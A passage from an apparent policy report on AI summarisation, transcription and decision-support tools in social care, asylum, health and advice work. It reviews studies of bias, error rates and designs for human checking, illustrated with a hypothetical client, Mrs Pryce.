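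Family history reflects actual harm as well as surveillance. The Colorado score also predicted harm recorded by hospitals, whose data the model had never used, across racial, ethnic and income groups. Neither randomised trial found that racial gaps grew when staff had the score but still made the decision themselves. Workers have their own biases, and a low score may have prompted the Colorado teams to question an assumption about a Black family with little history.

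The largest body of evidence on race comes from Allegheny County, where over half of referrals involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after the county introduced its score. Before the score, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving White children. The score narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The changes were concentrated among high-risk referrals, for which an investigation became the default.

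The study was not a randomised trial, and it assumes that the gaps would otherwise have continued on their earlier trend. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein also lead the research programme behind such tools, so they have an interest in the result. In a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the same tool left disparities roughly unchanged. They agree with Grimon and Mills, though, that disparities were smaller when people made decisions with the tool than if the algorithm had decided alone.

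On balance, the studies found little evidence that showing staff a score widens existing racial gaps, and some evidence that it can narrow them. They are much less reassuring about basing decisions on the score alone. Because the studies measure change from current practice, a tool could do well in them even if the agency's decisions were unfair before and stayed unfair.

Mrs Pryce's file has the same weakness on a small scale. Each time the office phones her despite its agreement to write, she misses the call and her file gains another entry for failing to respond. A score would count those entries against her. An adviser could discount them, but only if the summary included the reason for them as well as the count.

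## Audits of AI-written client records, and what staff report

Unlike a score, a written summary can include the reason Mrs Pryce missed her calls. But any summary leaves out most of a long file, and what it leaves out may depend on who the client is. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether summaries of care records change when only the client's gender changes.

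### The same notes with the gender changed

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), started with a London council's records on 3,046 older people from 2010 to 2020. He selected passages of 200 to 500 words in which social workers described each person's needs at an assessment. He dropped any that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's gender were reversed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

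He then had Meta's language model Llama 3 rewrite each passage with the gender swapped. He discarded any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or in the words per sentence, apart from words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). Two of the models, Meta's BART and Google's T5, date from 2019. The other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, date from 2024. (LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) mentions 29,616 pairs of summaries, but there were half as many pairs.)

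The test rests on a standard called counterfactual fairness. If x is everything in the notes except gender, and S is the summary with gendered words set aside, a model meets the standard when

P(S | x, woman) = P(S | x, man)

The formula compares probabilities because these models can produce different text from identical notes. A difference between two summaries could therefore be due to chance, so Rickman looked for differences that persisted across thousands of summaries. He counted the words in them that appeared on lists of terms for each theme.

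| Terms used in summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma's summaries of women contained 4.5% fewer terms for physical health and 7.5% fewer for mental health than its summaries of the same people described as men. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference on any theme or single word. The 2019 models' summaries varied somewhat with gender, but less than Gemma's.

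Rickman also scored the tone of the summaries with three automatic tools, but rejected one because it rated otherwise identical notes differently depending on gender. The other two tools' scores were barely correlated (0.09), but both tools rated Gemma's summaries of women more positively than those of men. Councils allocate care by need, so a more positive summary can count against a client.

### Softened and missing needs

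Gemma's summary of one man's notes listed hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. When the same notes were about a woman, the summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma described another man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", but described a woman with the same notes as independent "despite her limitations".

The word counts show that these were not isolated cases. In 3,702 summaries for each gender, Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It also began many more of the women's summaries by describing the document, with phrases such as "The text describes". In a summary limited to 50 tokens (about 40 words), such an opening leaves less room for diagnoses, which may explain some of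 the omissions.

To check whether the models omitted women's conditions or invented men's, Rickman searched the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms. He found only 18 invented terms across all four models, or about one for every 1,600 summaries, and concluded that the differences came mainly from omission. The search would not have detected an invented fall or family quarrel. The study also gives no overall rate of omission, because it measured only how summaries of women and men differed, and so would have missed a model that left hearing loss out of everyone's summary.

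No social worker used these summaries to make a decision, so their effect on care is unknown. An assessor who meets the client may correct a misleading first impression, though Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect this to remove the whole effect. Advisers can't easily spot the problem because each sees only one version.

The notes were also much shorter than a client's full file, partly because the secure computer Rickman had to use could not process longer ones. They came from one council and covered only older people. But he found the same pattern in about 400 artificial case notes, which he published with his code.

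### Newer models

Rickman tested small versions of Gemma and Llama 3, with seven and eight billion parameters, and both models now have successors. His figures can't be applied to the larger models in many current products. LSE said in 2025 that it was unclear which models councils were using.

A newer model isn't necessarily fairer. Gemma's summaries differed more by gender than those of T5, which Google had released five years earlier. A buyer also can't rely on a model's record at another task. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

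*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, reported that 15 of 16 studies found gender bias, though many tested older models such as GPT-3.5. This is a reason to test for bias, but not an estimate of how many models are biased, because researchers may be less likely to publish studies that find no bias.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026) concludes from Rickman's results that choosing a model is a clinical decision. The article also says that Gemma recast women's cognitive decline as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. But in Rickman's word counts, BART, not Gemma, used "emotional" more often for women, and it used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

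An office can repeat the test on its own notes before buying an assistant, and again whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. The test would show whether the summaries differ between groups of clients. To learn how much the summaries leave out for everyone, staff would still have to compare some of them with the full files.

### Failure rates and what they count

Rickman cites research by Van Veen and colleagues (2024) in which language models adapted to the task could outperform medical experts at summarising clinical text. He also cites reviews of cases in which people came to avoidable harm because workers didn't know about important details in their records. When nobody has time to read a file, an imperfect summary may be safer than leaving it unread.

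The British Home Office has used AI since April 2026 to summarise asylum claimants' interviews for the officials who decide their cases. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, from documents obtained by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 of them (22%) failed. If the Home Office chose those summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%.

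The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 45 summaries contained an invented fact, omitted something important or had a lesser fault. No matching failure rate exists for summaries that officials write themselves. The figure is therefore a reason to check these summaries, but it doesn't show that decisions have become worse. Each summary condenses a single interview, which is easier to check than years of notes by many people.

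Rickman counted inventions from a list of 54 medical terms, while the Home Office may have counted any fault on its form. The difference between their figures therefore doesn't show that the Home Office's tool is hundreds of times less reliable than the models Rickman tested. A supplier quoting Rickman's kind of figure and a critic quoting the Home Office's could both be describing the same tool accurately.

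In health care, much of the recent evidence consists of individual errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports findings from Healthwatch England, which represents patients, about AI tools that write up appointments. In one case described in Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*, a tool recorded that a patient had demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, when a scan had found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of it. Other tools confused drugs with similar names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions.

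Patients caught these errors, so such reports will omit mistakes that patients never saw or did not recognise. They also don't show how many notes were correct.

Ontario's Auditor General found that the province's procurement agency had approved AI note-takers that produced wrong, invented and incomplete notes. According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, officials replied that doctors must review every note, and that nobody had reported harm to a patient although about 5,000 doctors used the tools. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a doctor who overlooks an invented symptom would not know to report it.

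### What social workers gained

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, studied how British social workers use AI tools that record a conversation and turn it into notes. It published the findings of this project, *Transcribing trust*, in February 2026 as *Scribe and prejudice?*. Its researchers held 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes all 39 interviewees as social workers. But Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, says in the transcript of a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that most were social workers and the rest were senior managers and outside experts.

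The social workers were largely enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. One, who had often worked into the early hours, no longer opened her laptop at night or at weekends. Bruff was moved by some accounts of people working normal hours and seeing their families for the first time in years. The tools also made the job more accessible to some neurodivergent and disabled staff.

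Social workers said that clients gained too. Those who didn't have to take notes felt more present in meetings with families. One used the time she saved to message children about things like their day at school, which her statutory duties didn't require. Others cleared backlogs, and one could see four times as many people in a month.

Some staff also thought the tools recorded details they would have forgotten. This could improve the client histories that later advisers read. If a tool had recorded Mrs Pryce's own words in year two, her hearing loss might not have gone into the file as "declines phone contact".

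Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in the Scottish council area of Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that members of a pilot team had each saved an average of up to nine hours a week. The council then trained 1,100 staff without requiring them to use the tool, and about 300 now use it regularly. Even if those 300 each saved nine hours a week and nobody else saved any, the average for everyone trained would be only about two and a half hours a week.

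Morgan wants the time to go towards better relationships with families, not larger caseloads. According to the Ada report, another manager wanted to see whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A second visit could benefit a family on a waiting list, but the number of visits doesn't show whether either family got the right help. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that promotes legal rights in social care, notes in its summary of the report that councils mostly measured efficiency and had gathered almost no systematic evidence on the quality or fairness of decisions.

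### Errors that staff noticed in other people's notes

Even the most enthusiastic users had seen errors. In the most serious example, a tool wrote that a client had shown signs of suicidal ideation, although the client had said nothing about it. The social worker removed the statement before filing the note. Other notes contained wrong names or remarks about the weather, and one social worker had seen a mention of somebody's cat in a child's file. Several social workers found the tools' language too formal, and one called the way her tool referred to children in her care "horrific".

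No interviewees reported such errors getting into their own records, because they were confident that they caught them. But interviewees were worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records. Those who agreed to an interview may have been more careful than their colleagues, but the colleagues may have been just as confident, and people don't know about the errors they overlook.

The interviews establish that these errors happen, but they can't show how often. Suppose a social worker has filed 300 AI-written notes and remembers one false mention of suicide. Her tool may have made that mistake only once, or ten times, nine of which she missed. Estimating the rate would require comparing a random sample of notes with the recordings.

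A fair comparison would also include notes that social workers write unaided, since tired people forget and misremember things. Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, makes this point in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article with the same title as the report. She warns about the tools' risks but says that AI notes may prove as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better.

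### Two minutes or an hour

Councils make social workers responsible for checking each note before filing it, but there is little agreement on what a check involves. Some social workers read the note for about two minutes and paste it into the council's system. Others spend an hour, or go line by line for so long that they save no time.

Reported time savings therefore depend partly on how little people check. If a social worker needs 90 minutes to write up a visit herself and the tool drafts the note immediately, a two-minute check saves her 88 minutes, almost three times the 30 minutes she would save with an hour's check. Parker argues that councils should protect time for checking rather than count all the time saved as an efficiency gain.

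Careful checking also catches some faults more easily than others. A social worker who remembers the conversation can recognise an invented statement about suicide. Parker notes that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder to spot, since each sentence might be accurate.

Members of the public care whether anyone checks AI-written notes. Jed Meers of the University of York told the same webinar about a survey experiment with English carers. He and his colleagues randomly assigned the carers to read one of three accounts of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool took the notes and the social worker checked the summary. In the third, an AI tool took the notes and no check was mentioned.

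Carers who read the third account rated the assessment much lower on almost every measure. The AI tool with a check scored higher than handwritten notes on some measures, including transparency, and lower on others, including privacy. But the carers were judging a description, so they couldn't know how well the check worked. A council could win their trust by promising that a person reviews every note, even if the review usually takes two minutes.

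### How a false entry becomes client history

The invented mention of suicide did no lasting harm because the social worker caught it. Suppose nobody caught a similar error in Mrs Pryce's case. In year five, soon after her mother's death, she tells a caseworker that she "can't go on" dealing with the office by phone. The office's AI note-taker writes that she expressed suicidal thoughts. The caseworker has another client waiting and files the note without correcting it.

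The error adds something false and removes a second piece of evidence that she can't use the phone.

A year later, the office cuts Mrs Pryce's payment and she comes in for advice. Her adviser reads in the history assistant's summary that she is bereaved and has had suicidal thoughts. The adviser is careful and checks the note that the summary cites. The note matches, so the summary passes the check. The adviser decides that a formal challenge would put her under too much strain, and gently suggests that she accept the cut. Afterwards, the adviser records a "history of suicidal thoughts" in a new note.

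The file now has two entries by different members of staff, and the next adviser may take the second as confirmation of the first. If somebody corrects the original note, the copy will still be wrong. Checking the summary against the file would not reveal the mistake, because the file itself is wrong. Checking the original recording, if the office had kept one, or reading the entry to Mrs Pryce would reveal it.

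Mondaq's *AI Transcription*, a legal commentary, warns that an unchecked AI record may resurface months or years later, when it may be the only record left and hard to disprove. Social workers' records can reach the family courts, and *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that transcription tools are already affecting the integrity of social workers' documents.

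Even a low error rate matters in a long file. Suppose that 2% of AI-drafted notes contain a serious false statement and staff catch half of them, so that 1% of filed notes are wrong. A file of 300 notes would then contain three serious errors on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. If staff caught nine errors in ten, the chance would still be about 45%. A good summary of the file may make this worse, because it is more likely to include a mention of suicide than a routine appointment, and so could repeat a false one.

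Clients are well placed to catch these errors, as the NHS patients did, but only if they can see what the office wrote. Illingworth reports that asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary that the decision maker reads.

### Financial advisers' notes

*Generative AI in Advice*, a study by the investment research company Morningstar, examines how experienced, high-performing financial advisers use AI to communicate with clients, take notes and handle administration. It reports that some uses deliver consistent value, but adopting AI doesn't always produce results.

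This value is mainly to the adviser, such as time saved, and could be real without any client getting better advice. To find out whether clients benefit, researchers would have to compare the advice given by similar advisers with and without the tools.

The comparison could use file reviews like those of ASIC, the Australian regulator, but these can miss errors in notes written by AI. Suppose a client says he couldn't cope with a large loss, and the tool records that he could. A year later, the adviser relies on the note and recommends risky shares. An assessor who reads only the file would see that the advice matched the client's recorded circumstances and might grade it as good. To catch the error, the assessor would have to listen to the recording or ask the client.

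## Tests of different ways to build the human check

If an office tells advisers to check each summary, each adviser decides how long to spend on it. The office can instead build the check into the software, for example by hiding a suggestion until the adviser has formed her own view. Such a design may reduce wrong acceptance (following a wrong suggestion) or wrong rejection (turning down a right one). Several designs reduce one but increase the other, so reporting only one type of error can make a design look better than it is.

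### Judging before seeing the suggestion

If an adviser reaches a view before she sees the software's suggestion, a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs.

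The researchers built three "forcing" designs to make people think harder. In the first, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds to see it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

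| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by a quarter, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing ones. This drop seems to have offset most of the gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong. It may have happened because some people never asked for the AI's suggestion or stuck to their own answer.

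If those effects stayed the same for an assistant that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages. An office might still accept the lower accuracy if following a wrong suggestion would cost a client her income and ignoring a right one would only cause a delay.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking improved more on the full task, but both groups got better at spotting the ingredient the AI had missed.

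People who form a view first may still abandon it when it is right, as the pathologists who gave up correct estimates did. They may also defend it against conflicting evidence, as in Douglas County, where teams that had already decided treated a conflicting score as an objection to answer. Researchers have since applied forcing designs to other kinds of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can raise mental load and reduce performance.

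A further drawback in advice work is that an adviser who hasn't read Mrs Pryce's file can only guess at much of her case, whereas a participant could see the whole meal before answering. But the adviser can start by asking Mrs Pryce why she missed the appointment. The answer is evidence that doesn't depend on the file, and the adviser is more likely to ask if she hasn't already read a reason in a summary.

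### When an explanation helps and when it only persuades

With the ordinary designs in that experiment, people rarely caught the AI's errors, even though its explanation contained the clue. The AI went wrong by failing to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that something was missing. Yet with the explanation on screen, people found the right ingredient in only 8% of these cases, compared with 49% when they had no AI.

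A summary that omits Mrs Pryce's agreement to receive letters has the same fault, and finding the omission takes far longer than comparing a list with a photograph.

An explanation makes checking easier if it points the adviser to evidence outside the software and looking at that evidence is quicker than redoing the whole task. An adviser can check "Missed the call on 3 June; an earlier note records that she can't follow calls" by opening the note or asking the client. "Clients with this pattern of contact usually benefit from rebooking" cites no evidence the adviser can look at. It may make the suggestion sound more reasonable whether or not the suggestion is right, so advisers would reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more incorrect ones.

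Personal details can persuade in this way. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparable shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant had chosen. For half the participants, it used the same evidence but framed its arguments around their circumstances and values.

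This framing raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%, and roughly doubled the odds that they moved further towards the AI's choice. Participants noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy, so the effect would not have shown up in a satisfaction survey.

The experiment can't show that anyone chose worse, because there was no correct ranking. But the AI's ranking had nothing to do with the participant, so the extra movement can't reflect a better match between the shares and the person. Participants were also deciding for themselves, and an adviser might be less swayed by details of someone else's life. Still, nearly every sentence from a client-history assistant is about the client's circumstances. For example, "Given what she went through with her mother, a challenge may be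 too stressful" sounds considerate but gives no evidence that Mrs Pryce would find a challenge too stressful.

### Links to the source passage

A link makes a statement easier to check, so it should help the adviser discover that a suggestion is wrong, or that one she doubted is right. There is little evidence for this. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes a three-month project in England's education ministry, in which an assistant answered questions about policy guidance with links to specific sections. The central team's experts found this style suitable, but generalists found it less useful because they needed an answer in a voice they could quickly understand. A later version used different voices for different parts of an answer.

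dxw gives no error figures, so the project shows who liked the links, not whether the links prevented mistakes. Many of the medical students who opened their drug reference still missed the prescribing error, and a link can't reveal an omission or a mistake in the file itself.

For a summary, a short quotation beside each statement would probably work better than a link alone. The adviser could read "can't follow calls, letters only" without leaving the page and notice if the summary had described this as a preference. However, the quotations would make the page longer, and she may skim it.

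### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score should help the adviser decide where to spend her time. To do that, it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 statements marked as 90% certain are right. A calibrated score could reduce both errors, because she could focus on the doubtful statements and accept the others sooner.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence figure to an explanation made no significant difference. The figure appeared only when the AI was unsure, so this was a limited test of scores that appear on everything. Even perfectly accurate scores would not flag an agreement missing from a client summary, because the software can score only what it has written.

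General warnings did not make the hiring and lending professionals more wary of a biased model, or keep the medical students from missing errors. A warning about a particular gap, such as "14 scanned letters could not be searched", gives the adviser something to act on, but it is unclear whether advisers would do so. They will soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every file.

### The effort of correcting a suggestion

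Software may make it laborious for an adviser to report a suspected error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work with 2,784 American crowdworkers. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an experiment of the same size, evidently this one. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. About half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

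People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but was the same in an analysis that adjusted for other differences. The paper's abstract reports only that they accepted more wrong figures, so a reader could easily conclude that the extra work made people less accurate.

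The balance depends on how often the software is wrong. The researchers measured performance on seven tables, four of which had wrong figures, a far higher error rate than any office would tolerate. If an assistant is nearly always right, an extra step that discourages objections would prevent many needless changes but let through a few real errors. Accuracy would look good despite those errors.

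Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. An adviser may likewise notice a wrong date in a summary but miss a rule that the software has misapplied to Mrs Pryce.

Crowdworkers with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. In Los Angeles, by contrast, caseworkers who thought highly of the assistant scored better. This makes sense, since the caseworkers mostly saw right suggestions while the crowdworkers mostly saw wrong ones. It is a reason not to choose reviewers by their attitude to AI before knowing how accurate the tool is.

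Beck and colleagues propose that one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another correct the ones flagged as wrong. In an advice office, the adviser could click "this looks wrong" and carry on with the client while a colleague corrects the record. That would take the colleague's time, and the adviser would still have to decide what to tell the client.

### Caddy and the supervisor's approval

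With Caddy, a supervisor checks each answer and can add context before it goes to the adviser. Stanford Law School reports that the wait for an answer fell from ten minutes to four. *Building Caddy*, published by SCVO, the umbrella body for Scottish charities, gives the developers' argument for keeping the supervisor's check as a safeguard against AI errors.

Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices. Neither that account nor *Caddy*, the government summary of the randomised trial, reports how many advisers took part or whether the organisers randomly assigned advisers, offices or questions. Random assignment would matter for the comparison between advisers with and without Caddy, but not for the finding that 80% of answers passed without revision, which has no comparison group.

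That 80% is a pass rate. If a is the share of drafts that are correct, u the chance that a supervisor passes a correct draft and v the chance that she passes a wrong one, then

pass rate = au + (1 − a)v

Very different values produce the same 80%, as these invented figures show.

| Correct drafts | Correct drafts she passes | Wrong drafts she passes | Pass rate | Wrong answers among those passed |
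|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 87% | 17% | 80% | 2% |
| 70% | 95% | 45% | 80% | 17% |

In the second row, the supervisor often rewrites sound drafts, perhaps because she dislikes the wording. In the last row, she misses almost half the errors, and one in six answers that reach advisers is wrong. You can't tell these offices apart by their pass rates. The pass rate would even rise if tired supervisors began to approve everything.

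Two tests would measure how many errors the supervisor misses. Experts who don't know her decisions could grade a random sample of drafts, including some she rejected, against the rules and the client's question. Or the office could add drafts with known errors to her queue, count how many she approves and stop those drafts before they reach an adviser. If she approved 30 out of 100, her true miss rate would probably lie between 22% and 40%. The planted errors would have to be realistic and rare, because frequent ones would make her more alert than usual.

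The main burden of this check is the time it takes supervisors. Some advisers have asked to approve answers to low-risk questions themselves, and Caddy's developers plan a bank of vetted answers that would need no review. SCVO also mentions future automation for consistently correct responses. If "consistently correct" means that supervisors have repeatedly approved a response, an error they tend to miss could enter the bank and reach every adviser who asks that question. Grading answers independently before they enter the bank would reduce that risk.

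The supervisor also works from the question the adviser typed. If the question doesn't mention Mrs Pryce's hearing, the supervisor may approve an answer that is correct for most people but wrong for her, and the adviser might not question it once the supervisor has approved it.

### Checking the professional's own draft

Caddy drafts the answer and a person checks it. At Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, the clinician writes first and a tool called AI Consult checks her work, interrupting only if it finds a serious problem. The check runs whenever she moves on from a field such as diagnosis or medication. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks optional advice she can open, and a red pop-up requires her to acknowledge it before she continues. She can then change her decision or keep it.

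In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report on an AI decision support tool given to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The clinicians with and without the tool had 39,579 visits in total. (The abstract gives 39,849, but that doesn't match the sum of the two groups' visits.) Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

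In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That works out to a fall in treatment errors from about 57% of visits to 50%, so most of them remained. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, which would tend to make a real difference harder to detect.

Graders could see only the notes. If the tool prompts a clinician to record more of a patient's history, her notes will improve even if she would have asked the same questions without it. Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded and co-wrote the study, and its GPT-4o model ran the tool.

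The physicians' grades also show how reliable the colours were. The table compares the grades with the tool's final colour for each part of the visit. It includes clinicians without access to the tool, which ran hidden in the background during their visits.

| Part of the visit | Errors when red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
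| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Red treatment plans were twice as likely to contain an error as green ones, but a third of the green plans also contained an error. For tests, the colour was no guide to whether there was an error. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but a busy clinician could easily read it as approval.

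At first, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert outstanding, whether or not the clinician could see it, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, adjusted its thresholds, coached staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda made these changes close together, so the study can't show how much the coaching contributed.

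Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%. They seem to have learned what triggers the alerts, which may have made them better clinicians or only better at avoiding alerts.

### The later randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed with a trial that measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients, adding no incentives to use the tool.

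Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 23% lower, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. Given these results, a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

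Experts again preferred the AI group's notes, more often rating their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But patients' health did not clearly improve. Similarly, ratings at Alibaba were higher, but there were no fewer repeat contacts. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Since most of the alerts were sound, clinicians probably erred more often by rejecting good alerts than by following bad ones.

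Reviewers also accepted advice they should have rejected. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which the AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters included harmful advice. Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of the total, though follow-up found no patient who was harmed by it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), which appears to be the cited study, found that the tool's advice fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 8.0% of encounters. By these figures, the tool removed risks more often than it introduced them, but the counts don't measure how serious each risk was.

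### What transfers to advice work

The most useful thing to borrow is the order of work, in which the adviser decides before the software responds. If the software produces no comment, the adviser's own decision stands, and she has had to think about the case to reach it. If the software fails to retrieve something relevant, she is therefore roughly where she would have been without it, provided that she doesn't take the lack of a comment as approval.

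Timing matters as much. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to retract them. Similarly, a warning about Mrs Pryce's agreement has to appear before the adviser tells her to accept the cut. Penda also found that clinicians began to ignore alerts if the threshold was too low. It stopped asking for some details of patients' histories because clinicians could not realistically collect them all.

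The size of the effect is less likely to transfer. The tool compared short notes on one visit with clinical guidelines, and neither study tested whether it could find an old fact in a long file. The Kenyan clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, also made many errors for the tool to catch. An experienced adviser might make fewer, in which case a higher share of the tool's alerts would be false alarms.

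### Making people answerable

The best-known evidence that accountability makes people check more carefully comes from an experiment with a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The finding doesn't extend to every kind of accountability, since an adviser held accountable for keeping appointments short has a reason to check less.

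Paying for accuracy has not had the same effect. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no measurable difference. The bonus was only £0.75, and many participants may have thought they had no chance of winning it. They may also have been trying hard already, and a reward can't help someone who doesn't understand the rule they are applying. This result doesn't overturn the older one, because a bonus is different from having to explain a decision to a colleague.

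Penda's rankings held clinicians accountable for a process: resolving red alerts. Clinicians resolved more of them, although those with the most unresolved alerts lost some of their improvement towards the end. Because the measure relied on the tool's own alerts, a clinician who rightly rejected a bad alert looked worse than one who accepted it. The ranking therefore discouraged clinicians from rejecting good alerts, but it could also have encouraged them to accept bad ones. This did little harm while most alerts were sound, but it could do much more with a weaker tool.

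Visible monitoring can also have the opposite effect, as it did when workers relied less on AI because an evaluator could see their reliance. It therefore seems safer to hold advisers accountable for whether their advice was right than for how often they agree with the software. Someone who has read the file would judge the advice in a sample of cases. Such reviews are slow and expensive, and an adviser may hear about a mistake months after making it.

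### A client-history screen

Suppose Mrs Pryce's office builds these choices into its software. When she arrives, the screen shows her name, the decision she has come about and a box for her own explanation. Her adviser asks why she missed the appointment and types "didn't hear the phone". The summary opens only after the adviser has filled in the box. The office requires this step only when a decision could cost a client money, because it takes time and an adviser who had to do it for every change of address would soon type anything to get past it.

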